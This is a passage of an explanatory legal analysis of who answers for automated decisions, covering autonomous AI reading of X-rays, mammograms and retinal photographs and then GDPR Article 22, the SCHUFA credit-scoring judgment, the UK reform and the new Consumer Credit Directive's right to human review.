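In the EU, Directive 2013/59/Euratom sets radiation safety standards that member states must write into national law. Article 57 requires them to ensure that any medical exposure takes place "under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner". A practitioner is a doctor, dentist or other health professional whom national rules entitle to take that responsibility. The directive defines clinical responsibility as responsibility for "individual medical exposures", including "clinical evaluation of the outcome".

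A person can arguably be responsible for an evaluation without doing it. Suppose a radiologist chooses the software, sets its threshold and audits a sample of its reports every month. A hospital could argue that she is clinically responsible for all the X-rays it reports, including those she never sees. The word "individual" counts against this argument, because she would be answering for a system, much as a director of breast screening does. If a patient later asked why her X-ray had seemed normal, the radiologist could explain why she trusted the software but not what the image showed.

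The directive does not expressly require the practitioner to open every image, but national rules can be stricter. Germany requires two independent radiologists to read each breast screening scan, so those scans cannot be reported without a clinician.

### A certificate for chest X-rays

In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist if it finds no abnormality and leaves the rest to radiologists. Normal X-rays are a natural place to begin automated reporting because they make up a large part of a hospital's reading workload, and many are routine checks on people with no symptoms.

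The certificate allows Oxipit to sell ChestLink for autonomous reporting. It covers the product's safety and performance, but does not entitle software to practise medicine or release a hospital from its duties under radiation law. In an EU country, a practitioner remains clinically responsible for each X-ray, and national law determines whether she can fulfil that duty without looking at the image. Under official guidance in Great Britain, a trained person would have to evaluate the X-ray even if ChestLink had already reported it as normal. The European certificate has no legal force in the United States, where Oxipit would need FDA authorisation.

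The certificate also does not show how hospitals use ChestLink. A hospital can buy software that is certified to work alone and still have a radiologist check every report and sign it as before. If the hospital does let ChestLink work alone, nobody has assessed the X-ray, and any clinician named on the report is responsible only for the arrangement.

British regulators also separate the product from the way a hospital works. Mills & Reeve's *Regulator sets out its approach to artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the CQC as saying, "We do not assess or approve specific technologies". The CQC looks at whether a provider uses technology safely. Its *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* includes accountability among its principles and describes it as having clear mechanisms for dealing with harm that AI causes. A complaints procedure could meet that principle without a named person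 for each scan. The duty to have a person evaluate each scan comes from IR(ME)R.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, have tested leaving low-risk examinations unread by radiologists, a step that the Danish and Swedish programmes avoided. Their trial, AITIC, used Transpara, which Copenhagen also uses, to sort examinations by risk. Under the AI strategy, two radiologists read each examination that was not low-risk, with the software's support.

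ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that the trial included 31,301 women. Of these, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from several X-rays. Every examination also went through standard double reading so that the researchers could compare both strategies on the same women, which meant that no woman was given the all-clear by the software alone.

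According to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026), the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, a relative increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). But it also raised recalls by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%) and failed the trial's non-inferiority test on that measure. Both increases came from ordinary digital mammograms, where the strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and the recall rate rose by apparently 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, both rates were stable. The share of recalled women who had cancer held steady, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, so the extra recalls did not include an unusually high proportion of false alarms.

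The higher detection rate is weak evidence that hospitals can safely leave mammograms unread. An unread mammogram can't lead to a recall, so every cancer the AI strategy found was in the 36% of examinations that radiologists still read. The gain presumably came from the software's help with those. Evidence about the other 64% has to come from the cancers that ordinary double reading found among them and the cancers that appeared in these women later.

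Tests on past images give some idea of the risk. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, an editorial by Yao and Chae (2026), describes a Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the software rated as high-risk, they would have read about 70% fewer and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. An earlier Swedish simulation by Dembrower and colleagues, described in *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, used images from 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. Its "no radiologist" stream could take many women without missing any cancer that radiologists would have detected. These results depend heavily on where the researchers set the threshold, and a threshold that misses no cancers in a few hundred past cases may still miss some in a national programme.

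In the Spanish strategy, each low-risk examination saves two readings, not one as in Copenhagen, so saving 63.6% of the work leaves 63.6% of the women with no human reader. In a group the size of the trial, that is about 19,900 women.

A trial result does not authorise a hospital to work this way. An NHS service could not adopt the AITIC strategy under the present guidance on IR(ME)R, and an American clinic that adopted it would have no physician to name in nearly two-thirds of its reports. The Córdoba unit's own earlier practice was more cautious. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) covers a year of screening from March 2021 in which the software supported human double reading.

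### A retinal photograph that no doctor interprets

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the retina for this damage and gives a result without a clinician's interpretation. Staff at an ordinary medical practice take the photographs, and the system recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

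A retinal camera uses light, not X-rays, so neither the mammography regulation nor European or British radiation law would apply to it. American medical billing has a code for autonomous analysis of retinal images, so a practice can charge for the test even if no specialist has read the photograph. Authorisation and professional rules also allow the system to work alone, and American practices use it in routine care.

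Nobody signs the interpretation. The doctor who receives the result must act on it, for instance by arranging the referral, but doesn't need to be able to judge a retinal photograph herself. In the 900-patient study that supported the authorisation, the system identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and missed about one in eight. In the missed cases, a doctor who correctly followed the system's advice would have told the patient to come back in a year.

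The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said that it accepts liability for the system's performance. This gives the doctor some protection and the company a reason to keep the system accurate. It does not cover every failure, since a practice might still lose the referral or test a patient for whom the system is unsuitable. It also does not provide anyone who can explain to the patient what her photograph showed. A specialist may be able to do so later, but that explanation will come from a fresh reading and will not be the reason for the original result.

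| Software working alone | What has permission | Use in ordinary care | Who judges an image that the software rates as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink, chest X-rays | Oxipit may sell it in the EU to report normal X-rays | Depends on national law and each hospital's choice; official guidance excludes it in Great Britain | Nobody, if the hospital uses it autonomously |
| Transpara as used in AITIC, mammograms | A research trial with double reading in parallel | The Córdoba unit's routine use supported two human readers | Two radiologists in the trial's parallel reading; nobody under the AI strategy itself |
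| IDx-DR, retinal photographs | FDA authorisation to give a result without a clinician's interpretation | Yes, in the United States | Nobody |

### The proposal from New York's public hospitals

Six days after the AITIC results appeared, Mitchell Katz called for rules that would allow a similar arrangement. Katz, a specialist in internal medicine, runs the 11 hospitals of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he told a panel on 25 March 2026, if hospitals were ready to take on the regulations. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that, under his plan, AI would read the images first and radiologists would check only those it flagged as abnormal.

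Katz argued that the hospitals could make "major savings", because radiologists have become more expensive as demand for scans rises, and that AI could give more women access to breast screening. Sandra Scott, who heads One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital with little money to spare, agreed and called the idea a "game-changer".

Katz asked the other hospital heads why they should not press for changes to New York State's regulations. Changing the state regulations would not be enough for mammograms, because the federal regulation would still require a licensed physician to interpret each one. The FDA would have to rewrite that regulation, and Congress would probably have to amend the law behind it.

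David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, gave the panel's main safety figure. He said that for women who are not at high risk, a negative result from the AI his network uses is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Radiology Business cites no study for the number, but it is believable because it is close to Copenhagen's rate of 2.6 cancers per 10,000 low-risk screenings.

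Lubarsky's figure sounds more reassuring than it should, because few women who attend screening have cancer. Double reading in the Spanish trial found 63 cancers per 10,000 women, so a program that called every mammogram normal would be wrong for only slightly more than 63 women in 10,000. Three misses out of 63 detectable cancers is roughly one in twenty. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many cancers a radiologist would have missed in the same women, which Lubarsky's figure does not show. He also called the AI "actually better than human beings", though Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes the remark to Katz.

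Radiologists objected. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death" and that only someone with no understanding of radiology would propose it. Frances Quee, who leads the union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, welcomed technology that strengthens physicians' judgement but not technology that replaces it, and said the union would ask Katz to clarify his remarks (Doctors Council, 2026).

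Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health service, questioned the savings in a talk that AuntMinnie's *ARRS* covers. He said that radiology staff account for less than 1% of a $9.2 billion annual budget, which is under $92 million. The service expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years, so dismissing every radiologist would cover less than a thirteenth of it. Brunner also doubted that the technology was ready, and he expected plaintiffs' lawyers, legislators and lobbyists to resist any change in the rules. His budget argument is a good reply to the promise of large savings, but it does not address Scott's difficulty, which is that a small hospital may struggle to find a radiologist at all.

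The Spanish AITIC trial does not fully support either side. Suhail's prediction of immediate deaths is hard to reconcile with a strategy that found more cancers than double reading did. But the trial does not establish Katz's claim that hospitals could do this "at this moment", because two radiologists also read every mammogram. The savings would also be smaller in the United States than in Spain. American clinics normally use one reader, so 1,000 women's mammograms need 1,000 readings. A clinic that copied the Spanish strategy, with two radiologists for each mammogram the software did not clear, would need about 728, a saving of 27% before counting any extra recalls. Katz could save more by having one radiologist check each flagged image, but AITIC did not test that.

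*Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) points out that radiologists had heard such predictions before. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that software would soon replace them, and Semafor notes that their number in the United States has since grown. The profession now mostly argues about how to use AI. Around May 2026, the American College of Radiology approved steps that clinics can follow to use imaging AI safely, which it announced in *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026). John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, takes a similar position in *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference* (Southwick, 2026). He expects that physicians will have to use AI but does not accept it as a substitute for them.

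California's legislators have moved away from Katz's proposal. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) summarises a law that requires licensed providers to keep their independent professional judgement when AI informs care. This duty is easy to apply when a radiologist reads a mammogram with an AI score beside it, but it is less clear how it would apply when no provider opens the mammogram, because there would be no professional judgement for the software to inform.

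## When a credit decision counts as made by a machine

European radiation law makes a clinician responsible for every scan. Data protection law instead prohibits decisions that a machine makes alone, including loan refusals, except in three situations. Lenders and the credit agencies whose scores they use therefore need to know whether a refusal counts as a machine's decision. It may still count as one even if an employee is involved between the score and the refusal.

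### The prohibition and its exceptions

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Such processing includes profiling, in which software uses personal data to evaluate someone, as in credit scoring. Refusing someone a loan is serious enough to qualify, and the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

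The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, although the article is worded as a right. A lender can therefore breach it even if no applicant objects. The Court took this view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first judgment on the article's scope. The case is usually known as SCHUFA, after the agency involved.

Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the result. Even then, the lender can rarely base the decision on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

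The contract exception matters most to lenders, and its scope depends on the meaning of "necessary". An online lender that promises an answer within seconds needs automation to keep that promise, but it could offer the same loan with a slower, human decision. Few lenders qualify if "necessary" means that the loan would otherwise be impossible, but nearly all do if it means necessary for the service they have chosen to sell. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European regulators since replaced by the European Data Protection Board, leaned towards the strict reading in its 2018 guidelines. It wanted organisations to show that no less intrusive method would work, though it accepted that the volume of cases can make routine human involvement impractical.

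Consent is an awkward basis for a credit decision. In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at Bird & Bird, point out that consent would not be free because someone who withheld it would probably suffer for doing so. They think a lender could still argue that the decision is necessary for the contract. The CJEU did not examine that argument in SCHUFA because the referring German court considered only authorisation by national law.

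A credit agency would find the contract exception harder to use than a lender would, because the agency has no contract with the applicant. But the article refers to a contract with "a data controller" (an organisation that determines how and why personal data are used), which need not be the organisation that makes the decision. An agency could therefore try to rely on the lender's loan contract. The SCHUFA judgment also does not settle whether an agency can do this.

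### SCHUFA's defence and the Court's answer

The woman with the 85.96% score appears in the judgment as OQ. In October 2018, she complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, the German state that supervises SCHUFA. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

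SCHUFA argued that it only sent information to its business partners, who made the decisions about contracts. This defence is reasonable because, as Genicot observes on Verfassungsblog, SCHUFA grants no loans and has no contractual relationship with the people it scores. Similarly, a former employer's bad reference may ruin a job application, but we would normally say that the prospective employer turned the applicant down.

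The Court rejected the defence, and its argument is easiest to assess one premise at a time.

The Court first considered the word "decision", which the GDPR does not define. Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and the preamble adds that a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that the term was broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.

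The next premise, which nobody disputed, was that the score came solely from automated processing. This concerns how SCHUFA produced the score, so the Court could accept it without examining what people at the bank did with the score.

The Court then had to establish that the score significantly affected OQ. It relied on a factual finding by the Wiesbaden court that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a determining role in whether credit was granted. A broad definition of "decision" would not have been enough without the Wiesbaden court's finding.

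Finally, the Court considered what would happen if only the bank's act counted as the decision. The score would then be preparation, and SCHUFA would escape the restrictions on automated decisions. OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing, and the bank generally would not have the information to give her one. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection".

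This last argument is more about the consequences of a definition than its meaning. The Court had to work with the existing text, and it closed the gap by choosing the reading that left someone answerable. A legislature could have closed it in another way, for instance by requiring lenders to get the explanation from the agency.

The court concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person concerned. Such scoring is prohibited unless one of the three exceptions applies. SCHUFA had described its scoring as supplying information, but under the judgment it is a decision for which SCHUFA is responsible.

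The ruling does not relieve the bank of responsibility. The Court did not decide whether the bank's refusal was also an automated decision, but it allowed for the possibility, and the preamble gives automatic refusal as an example of such a decision. A single application can therefore involve two automated decisions by two companies. Article 22 makes both companies responsible as institutions and does not require either to name a person.

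The Court also did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was legal. The only law that might have authorised it was section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which sets conditions for the *use* of credit scores. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this was enough, since the section does not regulate the *creation* of scores. If section 31 did not validly authorise the scoring, SCHUFA would automatically be breaching the prohibition. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether it did.

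### Objections to the judgment

Genicot welcomes the result but doubts that it will be easy to apply. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that treats it as conclusive but not at one that treats it as one factor among many. Yet an agency must inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it can't know how every future customer, including employers and insurers, will use the score. He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, however it is later used.

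Counting every credit score as a decision would be simpler, and an agency could comply without investigating how lenders use its scores. But it would stretch the meaning of "decision" a long way. If a bank buys a score, ignores it and grants the loan, the agency does not seem to have decided anything.

Boardman and Lölfing consider the judgment's factual premise "questionable" because, in their experience, agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts to consider other factors and not to base a decision solely on the score. Boardman and Lölfing therefore expect uncertainty about the judgment's reach. They also think regulators exaggerate when they apply the judgment to AI decision systems in general.

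Their second point is fair, since the ruling requires the score to weigh heavily in the decision. Their first is weaker, because a contract is evidence of what a lender has promised to do, while the Wiesbaden court's finding concerned what lenders did. But the judgment gives no number of applications, refusal rate or comparison between banks, so other courts cannot take a numerical threshold for "almost all" from it.

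SCHUFA responded to the judgment similarly, saying that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually the only factor in deciding whether to make a contract. Even if that is true, it doesn't address the Court's test, which is whether a lender draws strongly on the score. A lender can do so while also considering other information, such as the applicant's income.

Other readings of the case are too broad. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by barristers in London, interprets Article 22 as applying whenever automatically generated information "significantly influences" a decision. Almost any useful score would meet that test. The Court's phrases, "draws strongly" and "a determining role", require more influence than that.

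The judgment does not record that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse OQ, although Noguera (2024) writes in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that one did. The difference matters because, if an employee had decided, the Court would have ruled directly on a human who follows a score. Instead, the ruling makes no exception for lenders who employ such a person. Noguera's description of the effect on business is better supported. Companies had believed that a human at the last step kept them outside Article 22, but after SCHUFA the score itself may fall within it however the process ends.

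### Two banks with 1,000 applications each

A hypothetical example shows the judgment's scope. Two banks buy scores from the same agency, and each receives 1,000 applications. The score suggests refusing the 300 that fall below the bank's cut-off and accepting the 700 above it, but a loan officer at each bank makes the final decision.

At Bank A, the officer departs from the score 5 times, each time to lend to someone below the cut-off. The bank refuses the other 295 low scorers (98%). This looks very much like the "almost all cases" in the judgment. If the Wiesbaden court's finding was enough, Bank A's figures should normally be enough too, which would mean the agency made an automated decision about these applicants. The officer's signature on each file would not by itself protect the agency.

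At Bank B, the officer departs from the score on 150 applications, or 15% of the total, and records her reasons. The rate at Bank A is 0.5%. Bank B's higher rate does not by itself show that a human is in charge, because it counts both loans to low scorers and refusals of high scorers, and only the loans to low scorers weaken the connection between a low score and a refusal.

| | Bank A | Bank B, if it mostly lends to low scorers | Bank B, if it mostly refuses high scorers |
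|---|---|---|---|
| Departures from the score | 5 | 150 | 150 |
| Loans to applicants below the cut-off | 5 | 120 | 10 |
| Refusals of applicants above the cut-off | 0 | 30 | 140 |
| Low scorers refused, out of 300 | 295 (98%) | 180 (60%) | 290 (97%) |

Suppose 120 of Bank B's departures are loans to low scorers. The bank then refuses only 60% of low scorers, and the agency has a good argument that the bank decides. A court could still find that the bank draws strongly on the score, because it refuses 60% of low scorers and only 4% of high scorers. The CJEU set no threshold, so a national court would have to decide.

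Suppose instead that 140 departures are refusals of applicants with high scores, perhaps because their incomes are too low. The officer has worked just as hard and written just as many reasons, but an applicant below the cut-off is hardly better off than at Bank A, because her low score still almost always leads to refusal.

Bank A's remaining argument is that its officer may have read every file carefully and found that the low scorers really were bad risks, so she would have refused most of them without seeing the score. We would expect a high rate of agreement both from a careful officer with an accurate score and from a careless officer with any score. The Wiesbaden court found that low scores *lead* to refusals, which is a claim about cause. A court that took Bank A's argument seriously would need to know what the officer saw and whether she formed her own view.

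Bank B's recorded reasons are useful evidence of such a view, but only for the 150 cases in which she disagreed with the score. If she writes nothing when she follows the score, the file of a refused applicant with a low score looks the same at both banks. Agreeing is then also easier for her, because only disagreeing creates paperwork.

The example also supports Genicot's concern. The agency sold both banks the same product, yet it may have made decisions about Bank A's applicants and none about Bank B's. It can't tell when either bank departs from its scores unless the bank reports it. The Advocate General, who advised the Court before the judgment, would have asked whether the lender drew strongly on scores "in accordance with consistent practice". The Court left those words out of its ruling but relied on a finding about banks' general practice, so a court is likely to look at the pattern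 of refusals as well as the individual file.

If a bank calculates the score itself, it is the only company that could be responsible, because it made any decision there was. The dispute is then about whether a bank officer took a real part in that decision.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

Article 22 refers only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing and does not mention "meaningful human involvement". If "solely" is read literally, any human contribution would take a decision outside the article, so a lender could avoid it by having someone press a button.

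Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. If a person routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as made by a machine. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has given similar advice in its guidance on AI. It expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the machine's recommendation, consider other factors and be able to overrule it.

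These conditions concern the reviewer's data and authority more than how often she departs from the score. At Bank A, an officer who sees only a name and a score lacks the relevant data. An officer who sees the full file but needs a manager's permission to lend below the cut-off may lack the authority. An officer with both the data and the authority could depart from the score only 5 times in 1,000 and still be meaningfully involved, though her bank should expect a regulator to ask for proof.

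The time a loan officer spends on each file is practical evidence of whether she or the machine made the decision. A bank that allows her two minutes will struggle to claim that she weighed bank statements, employment history and the applicant's explanation of an old debt. Reviewing 1,000 applications takes about 33 hours at two minutes each, which is less than a working week, but 333 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, at 20 minutes each. Lenders automated these decisions because of the cost of reviewing each file properly.

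The officer's meaningful involvement may keep the bank's own refusal outside Article 22, but the agency's score is still automated. The agency's position depends on how strongly the bank draws on that score. Even careful work by the officer helps the agency only if it makes the outcome depend less on the score.

An officer who passes this test may still trust a wrong score because of automation bias.

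### The British reform

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Article 22 at first stayed largely the same. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so it does not bind British courts. Cloisters argued in its commentary that the judgment had great persuasive value and that a British court should take a similar approach.

In the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Parliament replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. An earlier bill that failed to pass before the 2024 election contained the same words. Cloisters traced the idea to the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines.

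Under the Act, anyone judging whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so the more a lender relies on a score to refuse credit, the harder it is to present the refusal as a human decision. Ministers may also make regulations specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

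The larger change is in the legal consequences of a decision being solely automated. In the EU, a lender that makes such decisions must meet one of the three exceptions. In the United Kingdom, a comparable restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. A lender using ordinary financial data may refuse applicants automatically if it has a lawful basis for using the data and provides safeguards. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

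At a British Bank A, the quality of the officer's involvement would therefore determine whether applicants are entitled to these safeguards, but rarely whether the bank may refuse their applications. This gives the bank less reason to employ someone merely to confirm refusals, since it can automate openly and review the refusals that applicants contest. That is more honest than a token signature, but no person would ever look at most of the refused applications.

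The new articles do not settle whether a credit agency's score is itself a decision. They define when a decision is solely automated but largely leave the meaning of "decision" to the courts. A British judge could still adopt the reasoning in SCHUFA, although the argument about circumventing a prohibition is somewhat weaker now that the prohibition has mostly gone.

### What national courts have done with SCHUFA

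The judgment soon had an effect outside lending. Austria's public employment service had developed software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work, but counsellors made the final decision about support. A lower court had accepted this arrangement, partly for that reason. In December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling. It asked whether the estimate in practice determined the counsellors' decisions.

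The Austrian ruling goes further than the credit case in one respect, because the software and the counsellors belonged to the same organisation. The court treated the estimate's influence as a question of fact, which the counsellors' formal power to depart from the estimate did not settle. A bank with its own scoring system and a loan officer who goes along with its scores could face the same inquiry.

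In Germany, people with low scores have sued SCHUFA directly. Regional courts in Bamberg and Bayreuth found in 2025 that its scoring had infringed Article 22 and awarded the claimants damages. Other courts dismissed similar claims because the claimant had not shown that a lender drew strongly on the score. Most of these decisions come from lower courts, and they depend as much on the evidence in each case as on the law.

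A refused applicant would struggle to prove that a low score almost always leads to refusal, because the evidence is in the bank's records of its other applicants. An applicant to Bank A would need to know about the other 299 people below the cut-off. However, the GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the data protection principles, as the CJEU noted in SCHUFA, and a court could use this to demand more from the agency. A regulator is also better placed than an individual to ask a bank for its refusal figures.

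In February 2024, the German federal government tried to remove the doubt about section 31 by proposing a new provision that would have regulated the creation of scores as well as their use. Parliament did not pass it before the early election of 2025.

### The EU proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data rules. The proposal would have stated when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also have clarified that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

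AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected to what it described as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The rewording alone might have changed less than this suggests, since "prohibited unless one of three conditions applies" and "allowed only if one of three conditions applies" permit the same decisions. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, so the wording still matters somewhat. The clarification about contracts would have mattered more to lenders because it would have favoured the generous reading of "necessary". Under that reading, Bank A could dismiss its loan officer and refuse the 300 low scorers automatically, as long as it offered human review to those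 who asked.

The member states appear to have rejected the change. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of their first compromise text, which circulated in early 2026, no longer contained the proposal on Article 22. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* lists changes on pseudonymised data, AI training and cookies but none to Article 22, and the summary of the GDPR amendments in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists none either. Summaries can leave things out, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that the governments want to keep the present wording.

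The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that it should do so in February 2027, after which Parliament, the governments and the Commission can negotiate a final text. The Commission's version could return in those talks. As of December 2026, Article 22 has not changed since the CJEU interpreted it, and a lender in the EU that refuses people automatically still needs one of the three exceptions.

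## The refused applicant's right to a reason and to a human review

A lender in the EU that refuses people automatically, relying on the contract exception or on their consent, must let them ask for a human to intervene. Since 20 November 2026, lenders have also had a broader duty under the new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023). Article 18(8) gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data".

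Article 22(3) of the GDPR protects an applicant only if the decision was solely automated, so a lender can try to avoid it by pointing to a loan officer. That argument fails under the directive, which applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing. The hypothetical Banks A and B both used an agency's score, so both would owe their applicants human intervention, however carefully their officers worked. A lender could avoid the duty only by assessing people without any automated processing, and very few still do.

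### What the applicant can ask for

Under Article 18(8), an applicant can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give the lender her view and ask it to review the assessment and the decision.

The lender assesses whether the applicant can repay, then decides whether to lend. A reviewer who finds that the software used the wrong income can correct the assessment, but the lender may still refuse the loan, because a favourable assessment does not oblige it to lend. The European Union (2023) states in the directive's preamble that a review need not end in a loan.

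The reviewer has less freedom to approve a loan, because Article 18(6) allows one only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet their obligations. A reviewer can't approve an applicant out of sympathy alone, but has to find a mistake in the assessment or something it left out.

Some applicants will have a good argument that the assessment left out relevant information. Article 18(11) prohibits an assessment based exclusively on credit history, yet many lenders refuse anyone whose agency score is below a cut-off, regardless of income. If the score reflects only past borrowing, the refusal looks hard to defend.

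The two laws also treat human intervention differently. The GDPR lists it as one safeguard, beside the right to give a view and the right to contest the decision. In the directive, it consists of the explanation, the hearing and the review. *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, by Guillem Izquierdo, describes these as three possible safeguards. One could argue from this that a person must take responsibility for the explanation too, and that a paragraph generated and sent by software would not be enough. A lender could reply that an explanation can be clear whoever wrote it. The directive is probably too new for a court to have decided the question.

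The lender must give the explanation, even if a credit agency calculated the score. In SCHUFA, the CJEU worried that the agency would not have to explain the score and that the bank would be unable to. The directive addresses the second concern by requiring the bank to explain the score's logic. The bank will need to learn that logic from the agency, presumably under their contract, though Article 18 does not oblige the agency to supply it.

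An applicant can use these rights only if she knows about them. Under Article 18(9), the lender must tell her about a refusal without delay. Where applicable, the lender must also tell her that the assessment relied on automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision. If the refusal followed a check of a credit database, the lender should, according to the preamble, give her the result, the details of the database and the categories of data considered. But she has to ask for the full explanation.

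### Late national laws

A directive works through national legislation, and an applicant generally can't enforce it directly against a private lender. Member states had to adopt their laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later. Most missed the first deadline, and by February 2026 the European Commission had begun proceedings against 23 of the 27 states for failing to notify it that they had fully transposed the directive into national law. CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists every member state except Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia.

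A state on the list may still have a law. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation*, a tracker for compliance departments, records France as having fully transposed the directive in September 2025, but the Commission still wrote to France. Perhaps it considered the French measures incomplete, or France had not notified all of them. Malta's financial regulator was revising its rulebooks in November 2025, according to Chambers' *Malta's transposition of the Consumer Credit Directive II*. Monthio's *CCD2 implementation. What has happened and what it means for lenders* reports that Denmark's parliament had passed a law that would take effect on the November 2026 date.

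The Commission sent its letters at least nine months before the directive applied, so several of the 23 countries have probably acted since. In a country that has not, a refused applicant can still rely on the GDPR, which needs no national law to take effect.

### What the rules leave open about the reviewer

The directive does not require the lender to name the reviewer, so an applicant who exercises her right to human assessment may receive a reply that no individual has signed.

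It also does not set a rank for the reviewer. Under the preamble, lenders should prove the knowledge and competence of their staff "at the level of the company", and member states may set requirements for individual employees. A junior employee could conduct the review if the company as a whole could show adequate training.

Article 18(8) does not explicitly require that the reviewer have the authority to reverse a refusal, but the right to a review would mean little if the reviewer could only confirm the decision. Under the European regulators' guidelines on the GDPR, human involvement counts as meaningful only if the person has authority and competence, and a court could easily adopt the same standard here.

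The reviewer can be the person who made the first decision. At Bank B, the loan officer who refused an application could reconsider it herself. She would know the file well but might be reluctant to admit a mistake. Article 22(3) also does not explicitly require a different reviewer, though the problem arises less often in the cases it covers because no human took a real part in the first decision.

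The lender must announce a refusal "without delay", but the directive sets no time limit for the review. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has one month to tell a person what it has done about a request under Article 22, and it can extend this by two months for complicated requests. This deadline covers an applicant whom software alone refused, but one whom a loan officer refused with the help of a score may have no deadline unless national law sets one. Even a three-month wait makes a review almost useless to someone who needs a loan to repair the car she drives to work. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, argues more generally that the directive needs the GDPR and the EU's AI Act to complement it.

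### What counts as an explanation

The most detailed guidance on what an applicant must be told comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union judgment that arose from a dispute over a telephone contract worth €10 a month.

A mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency objected that the logic was a trade secret. It had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

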